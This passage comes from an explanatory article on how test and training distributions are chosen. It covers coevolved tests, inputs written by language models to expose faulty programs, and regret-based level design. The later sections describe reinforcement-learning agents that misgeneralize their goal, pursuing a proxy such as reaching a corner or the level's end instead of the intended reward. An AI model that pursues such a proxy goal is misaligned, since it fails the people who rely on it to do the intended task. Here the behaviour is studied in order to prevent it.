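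They also let the search evolve several sets of ranges for each program. If one bug appears only when the input is 1 and another only when it is 1,000, a single range containing both values gives each test only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a given bug. Two narrow ranges, one around each value, make both bugs easier to find. Across eight programs, multiple sets exposed 33% more bugs on average than single sets with the same number of tests.

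Evolving the ranges takes a lot of computing, which is worthwhile only if testers use the ranges repeatedly. For a text-replacement program, the search ran almost three times as many tests as a method that analyses the code, but exposed fewer bugs. The seeded bugs are also small mistakes in otherwise correct programs, so ranges chosen to catch them may not expose a program that takes a completely different approach, such as the small-factor filter for primes.

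### The hardest fixed distribution

Is there a fixed test distribution that is as demanding as the worst case? A result that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977 says that there is, in a particular sense. For a finite set of candidates and a finite set of inputs,

max over D of (min over f of the average loss of f on D) = min over R of (max over x of the average loss of R on x)

The left side is the lowest expected loss any candidate can achieve on the test distribution D, when D is chosen to make that loss as high as possible. It equals the right side, which is the expected loss of R, a random mixture of candidates, on its worst input, when R is chosen to make that loss as low as possible.

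The left side is never larger than the right. On any distribution D, the best single candidate does at least as well as the average member of a mixture, and the mixture's average loss on D cannot exceed its loss on the worst input. Equality follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

The earlier example shows how this works if each group counts as one input and we add a third candidate, C, with error rates of 20% on the large group and 4% on the small one. The hardest distribution draws about 29% of its inputs from the large group and 71% from the small one. On that distribution, B and C both have an error rate of about 8.6%, and A does much worse. A mixture that uses B 76% of the time and C 24% of the time also has an expected error rate of 8.6% on each group, which is better than B's guarantee of 10%.

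However, the hardest distribution does not select a robust candidate. B and C tie on it, even though C gets 20% of the large group wrong and B never gets more than 10% wrong on either group. Only the mixture achieves the low worst-case error, and only if whoever chooses the input cannot see which candidate was randomly drawn. The principle is more useful for proving limits, because the best candidate's error rate on any distribution is a lower bound on the error rate a mixture can guarantee across all inputs.

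Finding the hardest distribution also requires knowing all the candidates. In *Average Case Complexity under the Universal Distribution Equals Worst-Case Complexity*, Li and Vitányi (1992) studied a single distribution under which every algorithm's average performance is nearly as bad as its worst case. This universal distribution gives input x a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A list of a thousand zeros is therefore far more probable than a typical list of a thousand random digits.

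They show that, under the universal distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always finishes stays within a constant factor of its worst case as the input length n grows. A program can find the algorithm's slowest input of length n by trying every input of that length. This program needs only the algorithm's code, the number n and a few instructions, so the slowest input has a short description compared with most inputs of its length. The universal distribution therefore gives it a substantial probability.

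For example, the simplest version of quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if the list is already sorted. A uniformly random order will practically never be the sorted one, so random tests would miss this weakness. Sorted lists are easy to describe, so they are common under the universal distribution.

Nobody can use this distribution directly, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. The constant factor can also be very large, since it grows exponentially with the length of the algorithm's code. Still, the result suggests including simple, regular inputs, such as empty lists, sorted lists and repeated values, as well as random ones. Charton's log-uniform sampling also favors simpler inputs by making short numbers more common.

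### What robustness costs

In 10,000 uses with the original 95 to 5 mix, choosing B over A raises total errors from 390 to 525 but cuts errors on the small group from 200 to 50. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is and whether the mix is likely to change.

Wide training distributions can also make candidates too cautious. Suppose a robot must choose how hard to push a box without knowing how slippery the floor is. If it trains on floors ranging from ice to rubber, the best single push is a compromise that suits neither. A robot with memory can do better by making a small push first and adjusting to the result, but that takes time and a more complex controller.

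Learning takes longer as well. The robot hand in OpenAI's study needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn its task with all the randomisation, compared with about 3 years to reach similar performance in simulation without it. Noise can also hide the pattern that a candidate is supposed to learn. Nicolau and colleagues evolved formulas to fit data with and without random errors in the outputs. The noise usually made the results less precise, though on 3 of 21 problems it improved them when the sample was large, perhaps by preventing overfitting. Larger samples almost always helped. (Errors in the outputs are different from variation in the conditions, so this is only indirect evidence about domain randomisation.)

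Testing inputs that never occur in use leaves less time to test inputs that might. It can also exclude good designs. A spacecraft may need a circuit that works at 180°C, but requiring this of an office telephone could rule out a circuit that is smaller, cheaper or more accurate at room temperature. Designers have to choose the range of test conditions before they see how candidates fail, so most of their tests may cover conditions that every candidate handles easily.

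## Tests that adapt to the solutions

Coevolution changes the tests during the search. It simultaneously selects candidate solutions that pass the tests and test inputs that make candidates fail, so the test distribution depends on what the current candidates get wrong.

The algorithm keeps a population of candidates and a population of tests. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, describe it as a loop. The computer runs every candidate on every test and records G(t, s) = 1 if candidate s passes test t and 0 if it fails. In the simplest version, with n tests and m candidates, the scores are

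score of candidate s = (sum over t of G(t, s)) / n

score of test t = 1 − (sum over s of G(t, s)) / m

A candidate's score is the share of tests it passes, and a test's score is the share of candidates that fail it. The highest-scoring members of each population become parents. Mutation and recombination then produce the next generation of candidates and tests, which are scored in the same way.

Suppose 1% of the tests contain a kind of input that 60% of the candidates fail, while 5% fail each of the other tests. If each test leaves offspring in proportion to the number of candidates that fail it, and the candidates stay the same, tests with this kind of input make up 11% of all tests after one generation, 59% after two and 95% after three. A fixed distribution would have kept them at 1%, where they hardly affect any candidate's score. Once most candidates can handle these inputs, the tests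 that contain them leave fewer offspring and other tests spread.

### Sorting networks

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used this method to design sorting networks for 16 items. A sorting network sorts items through a fixed sequence of comparisons, and the aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. In 1962, Bose and Nelson found a design with 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reached 63 in 1964, then 62 and 60 in 1969.

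Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks at a time without evolving the tests. He started every network with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best designs. The best correct network he found had 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a few imperfect designs. After the first few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the tests provided little information about which networks were better.

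He then placed a second population on the same grid as the networks. Each member, which he called a parasite, was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. A parasite's score was the number of its tests that the network at the same position failed. When an imperfect design spread, tests that exposed its flaw spread too, which kept the design from taking over. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the best known network.

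Hillis writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives only the best result with parasites and the best without. He also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but did not report those results in detail. His published results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from adapting the tests rather than just varying them.

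### Deciding which cells are in the majority

The density classification task shows why the most useful tests change as candidates improve. Each candidate is a rule for a cellular automaton, here a ring of 149 cells that each hold 0 or 1. All the cells update at once at every step, and a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its three neighbours on either side. Within a limited number of steps, the rule should turn the whole ring to 1 if more than half the cells start as 1, and to 0 otherwise. The task is hard because the answer depends on all 149 cells, but each cell's update uses only seven.

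Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, evolved such rules on a new set of starting patterns in each generation. They spread the patterns evenly over density, which is the share of cells that start as 1. Tossing a fair coin for each cell would instead give nearly all patterns a density close to one half, because the number of 1s among the 149 cells would have a mean of 74.5 and a standard deviation of only 6.1.

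A direct calculation shows which improvements each distribution rewards:

| | Patterns spread evenly over density | Unbiased patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patterns with 69 to 80 ones | 8% | 67% |
| Gain if an "always 0" rule also gets densities above 90% right | 10 points | Practically 0 |
| Gain if a good rule goes from 70% to 80% right on patterns with 69 to 80 ones | 0.8 points | 6.7 points |

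A rule that turns every pattern to 0 is right about half the time under either distribution. The easiest improvements to it help only with very lopsided patterns. Coin tosses almost never produce such patterns, so the improved rule scores no better than the original on unbiased patterns, but it immediately scores better on evenly spread ones. Once rules handle all the lopsided patterns, every good rule gets the same result on most of the evenly spread tests, so unbiased patterns would then be more useful.

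In almost all their runs, Mitchell and colleagues saw the same sequence of strategies. The first successful rules turned everything to 0 or everything to 1. Slightly better ones also got some extreme patterns of the opposite kind right. A large improvement came with rules that turn the ring to 0 unless it contains a long enough block of 1s, in which case they expand that block until it fills the ring. (Other runs found the same strategy with 0 and 1 reversed.)

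Selection tuned the length of the block to predict the majority well on a ring of 149 cells. This is a shortcut, since a ring can have a majority of 1s without a long block of them. It should also work less well on longer rings, where long blocks are more likely to occur by chance.

None of the runs found a rule as good as one that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand. Their rule first classifies small stretches of the ring. An ambiguous stretch produces a signal that spreads along the ring, and the rule then decides the answer from a larger stretch. Its errors occur only at densities near one half. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the runs' failure partly to the early strategies, which favour one of the two answers. Favouring one answer raises the score quickly but makes the best strategies harder to reach. The even spread of the tests probably also contributed, because it gave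 little reward for progress near one half.

Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, instead evolved rules in an environment that responded to the rules' progress, and reported a very significant improvement on the best known results. Ferreira (2002), in *Discovery of the Boolean Functions to the Best Density-Classification Rules*, reports 85.1% performance for a rule found by coevolving rules and starting patterns, and says the two best rules known at the time both came from coevolution. Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, later found a few thousand better rules with a combination of evolutionary techniques.

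Such a search depends heavily on how it scores the patterns. If patterns earned points just for defeating rules, they would quickly evolve to have 74 or 75 ones, where early rules do no better than chance. These tests would be even less useful than coin tosses.

### Tests that are too hard, cycles and forgetting

Tests can become so hard that all candidates get the same score, which is called disengagement between the two populations. Suppose three programs can sort lists of up to 5, 10 and 20 items respectively, and every test is a list of 100. All three score 0, so selection among them is random and may eliminate the best one.

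*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making tests less virulent, like parasites that do not kill their hosts. A test then scores higher for defeating many candidates than for defeating all of them. This helped in a simple model, and experiments with sorting networks suggested that it can also help on practical problems.

Cycling is another problem. In the density task, suppose most rules turn everything to 0. They fail on patterns with a majority of 1s, so those patterns take over the tests. Rules that turn everything to 1 then score perfectly and take over in turn, which makes patterns with a majority of 0s the best tests, and the original rules return. Each new set of rules scores much better than the last on the current tests, but every rule in the cycle is right only half the time overall. *Coevolving Cellular Automata* studies coevolution on this task and proposes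 a simple modification that significantly improved coevolution's performance.

The programs can also lose abilities they once had. Suppose every sorting program in the population handles the empty list correctly. A test that uses the empty list then gets no reward and dies out. If a later mutation makes one program faster but causes it to crash on empty lists, no remaining test exposes the fault, and the faster program can take over. The scores alone would show steady improvement despite the new fault.

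### Rewarding tests that separate candidates

One way to counter disengagement is to reward tests for distinguishing between candidates. A test makes one distinction for each pair of candidates in which one passes and the other fails. If k of m candidates fail a test, it makes k·(m − k) distinctions. A test that all candidates pass or all fail makes none.

Yo and de Jong combine this with difficulty. They rescale the number of distinctions so that it runs from 0 to 1, then give it a weight of 0.3 and difficulty a weight of 0.7. With ten candidates, this works out as follows:

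| Candidates that fail the test | Difficulty | Distinctions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The combined score favours a test that eight of the ten candidates fail over one that all ten fail. However, a test that all ten fail still scores higher than one that splits the candidates evenly, so these weights only partly protect against disengagement. Another version of the score gives more credit for a distinction if few other tests make it, since counting every distinction equally could fill the population with tests that all separate the same candidates.

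Yo and de Jong compared the methods on a density task with nine cells. The task has only 512 possible starting patterns, so they could calculate every rule's true score. Coevolution used 64 patterns at a time. With the same number of evaluations, all the coevolutionary methods found better rules than evolution on the full set of 512, especially early on. The version that gave extra credit for rare distinctions did best.

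The evidence is weaker than their tiny p-values suggest, because they ran each method only ten times and their significance tests treat successive generations of the same run as independent results. They also found that, in some generations of individual runs, rules' scores on the current tests were negatively correlated with their true scores, so selection favoured worse rules.

An archive protects against cycling and forgetting by keeping old tests even when they no longer earn points. In the density example, both constant rules would score 50% on an archive with one pattern of each majority, so switching from one rule to the other would not raise the score. In the sorting example, the archive would keep the empty list as a test.

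Archives cannot keep everything, so they need a rule for what to discard. The rule depends on the designer's goal, which might be the best average score or a set of candidates that includes the best on each test. Yo and de Jong describe archive methods that guarantee steady progress towards such a goal if the search keeps supplying varied enough candidates and tests, but the guarantee does not cover how long this takes.

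*The challenge of accurate evaluation* points out that changing the opponents or tests does not guarantee overall progress. It describes Pareto-coevolution, which treats each test as a separate dimension of performance. One candidate beats another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If the tests include both kinds of pattern, a rule that turns everything to 1 would therefore never beat one that turns everything to 0.

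### Test inputs written by language models

A language model can read the problem, and sometimes the program, and write an input aimed at a likely mistake, whereas mutation changes inputs without using any information about why a program might fail. Much of the recent work is only partly coevolution, because it adapts tests to candidate programs that do not change in response.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which two programs give different outputs. The model receives a competitive-programming problem and two attempted solutions. It can run code and look at the results before it writes a program that generates an input. Its reward is 1 if the solutions' outputs differ, 0 if they match and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules. A separate program, written by a language model, checks those rules.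 Ma and colleagues keep this checker only if it accepts all of their most reliable existing test cases.

They used the inputs to choose among 64 programs that another model had written for each problem. They ran all 64 on 512 inputs, and on each input the programs that gave the most common output received a vote. The program with the most votes won. The results below are the percentages of problems solved when Qwen3-30B wrote the programs:

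| Benchmark | Program picked at random | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the trained model's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| CodeForces | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

The trained model's inputs beat random ones by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. With programs from a larger model, the advantage was 1.5 to 5.5 points. Ma and colleagues also compared the trained model's inputs with official test inputs on three of the benchmarks. The trained model's inputs did better on USACO but slightly worse on LiveCodeBench and OJBench. On USACO, 16 official inputs gave better results than 64 random ones.

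The trained model also exposed a faulty program that the official tests had accepted. The problem is to remove adjacent pairs of numbers from a list so that the sum of their differences is as large as possible. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, the faulty program gave 167, while another accepted program gave 159. Checking every legal order of removal shows that 159 is the maximum, so the faulty program must have paired numbers that were never adjacent.

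In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs on a larger scale. They gave coding agents a problem statement from the contest site AtCoder and one human solution, and asked for a demanding set of up to 50 inputs. The agents saw neither the official tests nor the programs being checked. The researchers then ran the inputs on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, covering 106 problems.

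The inputs from OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9%. The inputs from five agents together exposed 906. These figures cover only the first 200 or so accepted programs for each problem, so they are not an estimate for the whole site.

Xie and colleagues required every input to pass a checker written from the problem statement alone. Before using a checker, they made sure that it accepted all the official inputs and rejected an empty one. They discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 they kept.

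The agents' tests caught slightly fewer faulty programs than the official tests. When Xie and colleagues reran the official tests on programs that AtCoder had rejected, those tests caught 93.6% of them, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the five agents' tests. Random inputs, with the same limit of 50, caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official tests. The official and Codex tests each caught faults that the other missed, so using both catches more than using either alone.

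Xie and colleagues also tried 41 newer problems from the site Codeforces, whose full official tests are not public. With 50 inputs, an agent caught 95.2% of 63 faulty programs, and the method behind CodeContests+ caught 80.9%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 33 points. The 63 programs include only those that at least one of the compared methods exposed, so we can use the percentages to compare the methods but not to estimate what share of all faults they would find.

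Being able to run code seems to help a lot. On a related set of 62 faulty programs, an agent that could run code caught 90.3%, while the same model caught 66.5% when it had to write its inputs in a single attempt. Combining inputs from four separate attempts closed about half of that gap, so the agent's advantage may come partly from more varied inputs.

### Selecting tests and training test writers

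In *EVOSYN* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes new problems, several solutions to each and several tests, and a filter decides which tests to trust. Du and colleagues evolved the filter itself. The best version scores each solution by the share of tests it passes. A test's score is then

(average score of the solutions that pass it) − (average score of those that fail it)

This is close to counting distinctions, but it also depends on which solutions the test favours. The method drops any problem whose tests all rank equally. The initial filter gave more credit to tests that more solutions passed, so a test that accepted everything would have ranked highest.

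Du and colleagues checked a filter on a small set of problems with human-written tests. The solution the filter ranked first had to pass the human tests, and the best and worst solutions had to get the same results on those tests as on the test the filter ranked first. Within 20 rounds, the share of problems that met both conditions rose by more than 10 percentage points. Models also improved more from training on filtered problems than on unfiltered ones. This comparison measures the value of the filtering but doesn't establish whether the tests are better than random or official inputs.

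Joint training comes closest to full coevolution. CURE, a 2025 method that Xie and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write both programs and tests. As the programs improve, the tests can improve too, but any errors in the tests also affect the programs.

*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents that correct each other while they build training problems. One writes test inputs, including some aimed at weaknesses in sample solutions. The other writes the scoring program and revises it if the solutions' scores fall within a narrow range. If a solution crashes on an input, the first agent treats the input as invalid and changes it. But a crash can also reveal a fault in the solution, so this rule can change inputs that exposed a real fault.

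Their problems have no known best answer, so the scoring program measures how much a solution improves on a simple baseline. After training on 200 of these problems, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 5.24 points higher on the FrontierCS benchmark than after training on HardTests. The two training sets contain different kinds of problems as well as different tests, so the result does not isolate the effect of the tests.

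### The need for a trusted answer

Hillis could easily check whether a list was in order, and counting the 1s in a starting pattern is just as easy. In most programming problems, though, working out the expected output is as hard as solving the problem. If the test writer gets that output wrong, a correct program fails the test, and a program that makes the same mistake passes.

Rewarding tests for being hard makes this worse as the candidates improve. Suppose 1% of proposed tests have a wrong expected output, and a good program fails all of them. If it also fails 2% of the valid tests, about a third of its failures come from wrong tests. If it improves until it fails only 0.1% of the valid tests, about nine in ten do. The test writer then earns most of its reward from its own mistakes, and the program can gain little except by copying them. (Regret, which the next section covers, is a way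 to avoid rewarding tests that no candidate can pass.)

Rewarding tests for separating candidates does not solve the problem, because a wrong test can rank a faulty program above a correct one. Suppose three of five tests contain the same mistake. A correct program passes the other two and scores 40%. A program that shares the mistake and fails the two valid tests scores 60%. Under Du and colleagues' formula, each wrong test gets +0.2 and each valid one gets −0.2, so the filter favors the wrong tests. Their human-written tests guard against filters that often do this, but do not check the answers for each new problem.

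Ma and colleagues avoid the need for expected outputs by checking only whether two programs disagree. If a valid input has only one right output, a disagreement on it shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. The vote that follows favours the most common output. If 10 of 64 programs are correct and 20 share a mistake, the 20 wrong programs outvote the 10 correct ones on an input that exposes the mistake.

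Xie and colleagues took expected outputs from eight human solutions that AtCoder had accepted. After comparing these outputs with those of up to 80 accepted programs, they withdrew 125 of their 729 claims that a program was wrong, because the eight reference solutions were the outliers. Of the withdrawn claims, 123 concerned a single problem, so the reference solutions were reliable on most problems.

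Votes among language models can fail in the same way. On the newer problems, a panel of model-written solutions outvoted the answer from human solutions on 15 of 1,795 inputs, and the human answer was right every time. Xie and colleagues settled such disputes with slow programs that try every possibility or, where that wasn't feasible, by analysing the structure of the problem.

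## Choosing training situations by regret

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if situations that separate that goal from the intended one are rare or missing in training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to collect a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, and a computer can generate as many different levels as needed for training.

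In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by accident on the way to the end.

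Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but scores badly because it behaves as if it had a different goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. To narrow them down, Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the character could walk through. The character kept moving right in all 114 trials, so "move right" is a better description of what it had learned than "go to the wall".

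Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse searches for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before their agents stopped relying on its usual location. In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Without that knowledge, a designer needs an automatic way to find levels that expose the problem.

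### A wrong goal that is nearly optimal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. The true goal is the reward the designer intends, and a proxy goal is a different reward that usually leads to the same behaviour. In the paper's main example, the true goal is for a simulated mouse to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is for it to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is.

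A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a chosen amount C short of the best true score. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment.

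Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and training finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α is no greater than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and has an average true score in deployment more than βC below the best possible.

To see why, suppose the mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.999, and a mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1. If ε is 0.01, both count as nearly optimal. (This is the bound p from the first section, with α in place of p.) If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the first mouse averages 0.1.

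The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends partly on which goal is easier to learn.

### Minimising the largest regret

The regret of policy π in level θ is the gap between its score and the best attainable there:

G(π; θ) = (the maximum over π′ of V(π′; θ)) − V(π; θ)

where V is the average true score. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy whose largest regret in any allowed level is as small as possible. The second theorem says that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its average true score is within ε of the best on every distribution over the allowed levels.

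The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every level, and the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε, however often each level occurs. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze where it could have reached cheese elsewhere, so it fails the objective even if such a maze comes up once in a billion draws.

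Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. This holds even if a different training method produced the policy.

However, ε is a much stricter tolerance in the second theorem. A policy can fail completely in 1% of levels and still have an average shortfall of 0.01, but a largest regret of 0.01 rules out complete failure in any level. The theorem gives a guarantee if the largest regret is low, but doesn't show how hard that is to achieve. In practice, training also has to find the high-regret levels. If the levels it finds have an average regret up to δ below the true maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

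### Levels that no agent can solve

A simpler approach would be to choose the levels where the agent scores lowest. The mouse that always goes to the corner shows what is wrong with this:

| Maze | Mouse's score | Best attainable score | Failure (1 − score) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

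Selection by failure treats the second and third mazes alike, but the mouse can learn only from the second. As the mouse improves, failure scores fall on the solvable mazes but stay high on the impossible ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting mazes that the agent failed. For most of the training distributions they tested, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect with a simulated hopping robot. An adversary rewarded for the robot's low scores could apply forces to the robot's joints. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

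### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Calculating regret requires the best attainable score, which designers usually don't know. Dennis and colleagues proposed a method called PAIRED that uses a second agent to estimate regret. An adversary network builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each make several attempts at the maze. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. Training adjusts the protagonist to reduce this difference, and the antagonist and adversary to increase it.

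An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents score 0. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore start simple and become harder as the protagonist learns.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes designed by people. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at one called Labyrinth and 18% at another called Maze. Agents trained against a failure-maximising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, respectively, and agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either maze.

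They prove that the protagonist has minimax regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and adversary jointly do as well as they can, but training may never reach one. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the adversary adapts slowly to changes in the agents. In a car-racing game, it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

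PAIRED could also miss a wrong goal that both agents share. If the protagonist and the antagonist both go to the corner, they get the same score when the cheese is elsewhere, so the estimated regret is 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not include PAIRED in their experiments, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Prioritised level replay and ACCEL

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method that needs no adversary network. It keeps a store of useful levels and repeats them. The version that Jiang and colleagues developed works as follows:

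1. With a fixed probability, the computer generates new levels at random and the agent attempts them without learning from them. The computer estimates its regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
2. Otherwise, the computer draws levels from the store, and the agent attempts them and learns from the results. The computer then updates their regret estimates.

The method is more likely to select levels with high estimated regret and levels that the agent has not attempted recently. It includes the latter because an old estimate may no longer be accurate if the agent has since changed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same sampling rule and describes the method as widely adopted.

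The agent does not learn from the new levels, because if it did, common levels would again influence which policy training selects. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share r of the training comes from random levels, the largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2r, for scores between 0 and 1. That is 0.2 when r is 10%, and 1 when r is 50%, which is no guarantee because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway.

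Random generation becomes inefficient when useful levels are very rare, so *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a step that edits stored levels. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing walls. It then estimates the agent's regret in the edited level and stores that level if the estimate is high enough. This works best if similar levels have similar regret. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, ACCEL's typical success rate was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for prioritised level replay.

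### Estimating the best attainable score

Both methods still need an estimate of regret. Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates that rely on the critic, the part of the agent's training system that predicts future reward. The first, positive value loss, measures how much the agent's results exceed the critic's predictions. The second, MaxMC, subtracts the critic's prediction from the agent's highest score in the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar estimate but replace the prediction with the agent's average score.

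That change may matter a lot for goal misgeneralization, because the critic can learn the wrong goal too. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic predicted a high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese in a maze once in 20 attempts, but the critic always predicts a score of 0.9. The true regret and the estimate based on actual scores are both 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, but MaxMC gives only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Positive value loss would also be low, since the mouse usually does worse than predicted.

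If the mouse has never found the cheese in that maze, even the estimate based on actual scores is wrong. The highest score so far is 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the maze looks unsolvable.

### The experiments with mice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL in three types of maze on a 13 × 13 grid:

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
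|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as open chests | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests |

They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. They ran each regret-based method with two estimates of regret, one using the highest score so far and the other using the exact best score, which a separate program calculated by finding the best route.

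Domain randomisation failed in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary mazes and were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they had learned to navigate but pursued the wrong goal.

The regret-based methods usually worked with much rarer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, they all succeeded with α at 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every positive α tested. At the lowest of these, 0.00001, the published settings imply that it generated about 1.6 million random mazes in each cheese task, of which about 16 were distinguishing. Domain randomisation generated about as many distinguishing mazes, but it used each one once, whereas ACCEL could keep them and fill its store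 with edited copies.

Longer training did not remove the difference. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually improved when α was 0.001, but at lower values, even 1.5 billion training steps did not bring it level with what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step because they also had to score new levels, but domain randomisation still ran for longer overall. This comparison used only three runs of each method.

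The size of the advantage depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers showed the mouse the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they showed each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small values of α. The thresholds of 1% and 10%, and the 2% in CoinRun, are therefore specific to their tasks.

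### Where the regret-based methods failed

ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests when it estimated regret from the highest score so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate. When a maze has only three chests, an agent rarely opens them all efficiently by chance, so its highest score so far is well below the best attainable.

For example, suppose an agent opens one of three chests on average in a distinguishing maze and has never opened more than one. Ignoring speed, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0. In an ordinary maze, it might open two chests on average and have opened three once, for an estimate of 1. The computer would keep the ordinary maze and discard the one that reveals the agent's wrong goal. ACCEL makes this worse by storing edited copies of the levels it ranks too highly. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in the same task.

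Prioritised level replay with the weaker estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed places where an agent trained with a regret-based method still failed to reach the cheese. None of the methods reliably kept the largest regret as low as the second theorem requires.

### What the method takes for granted

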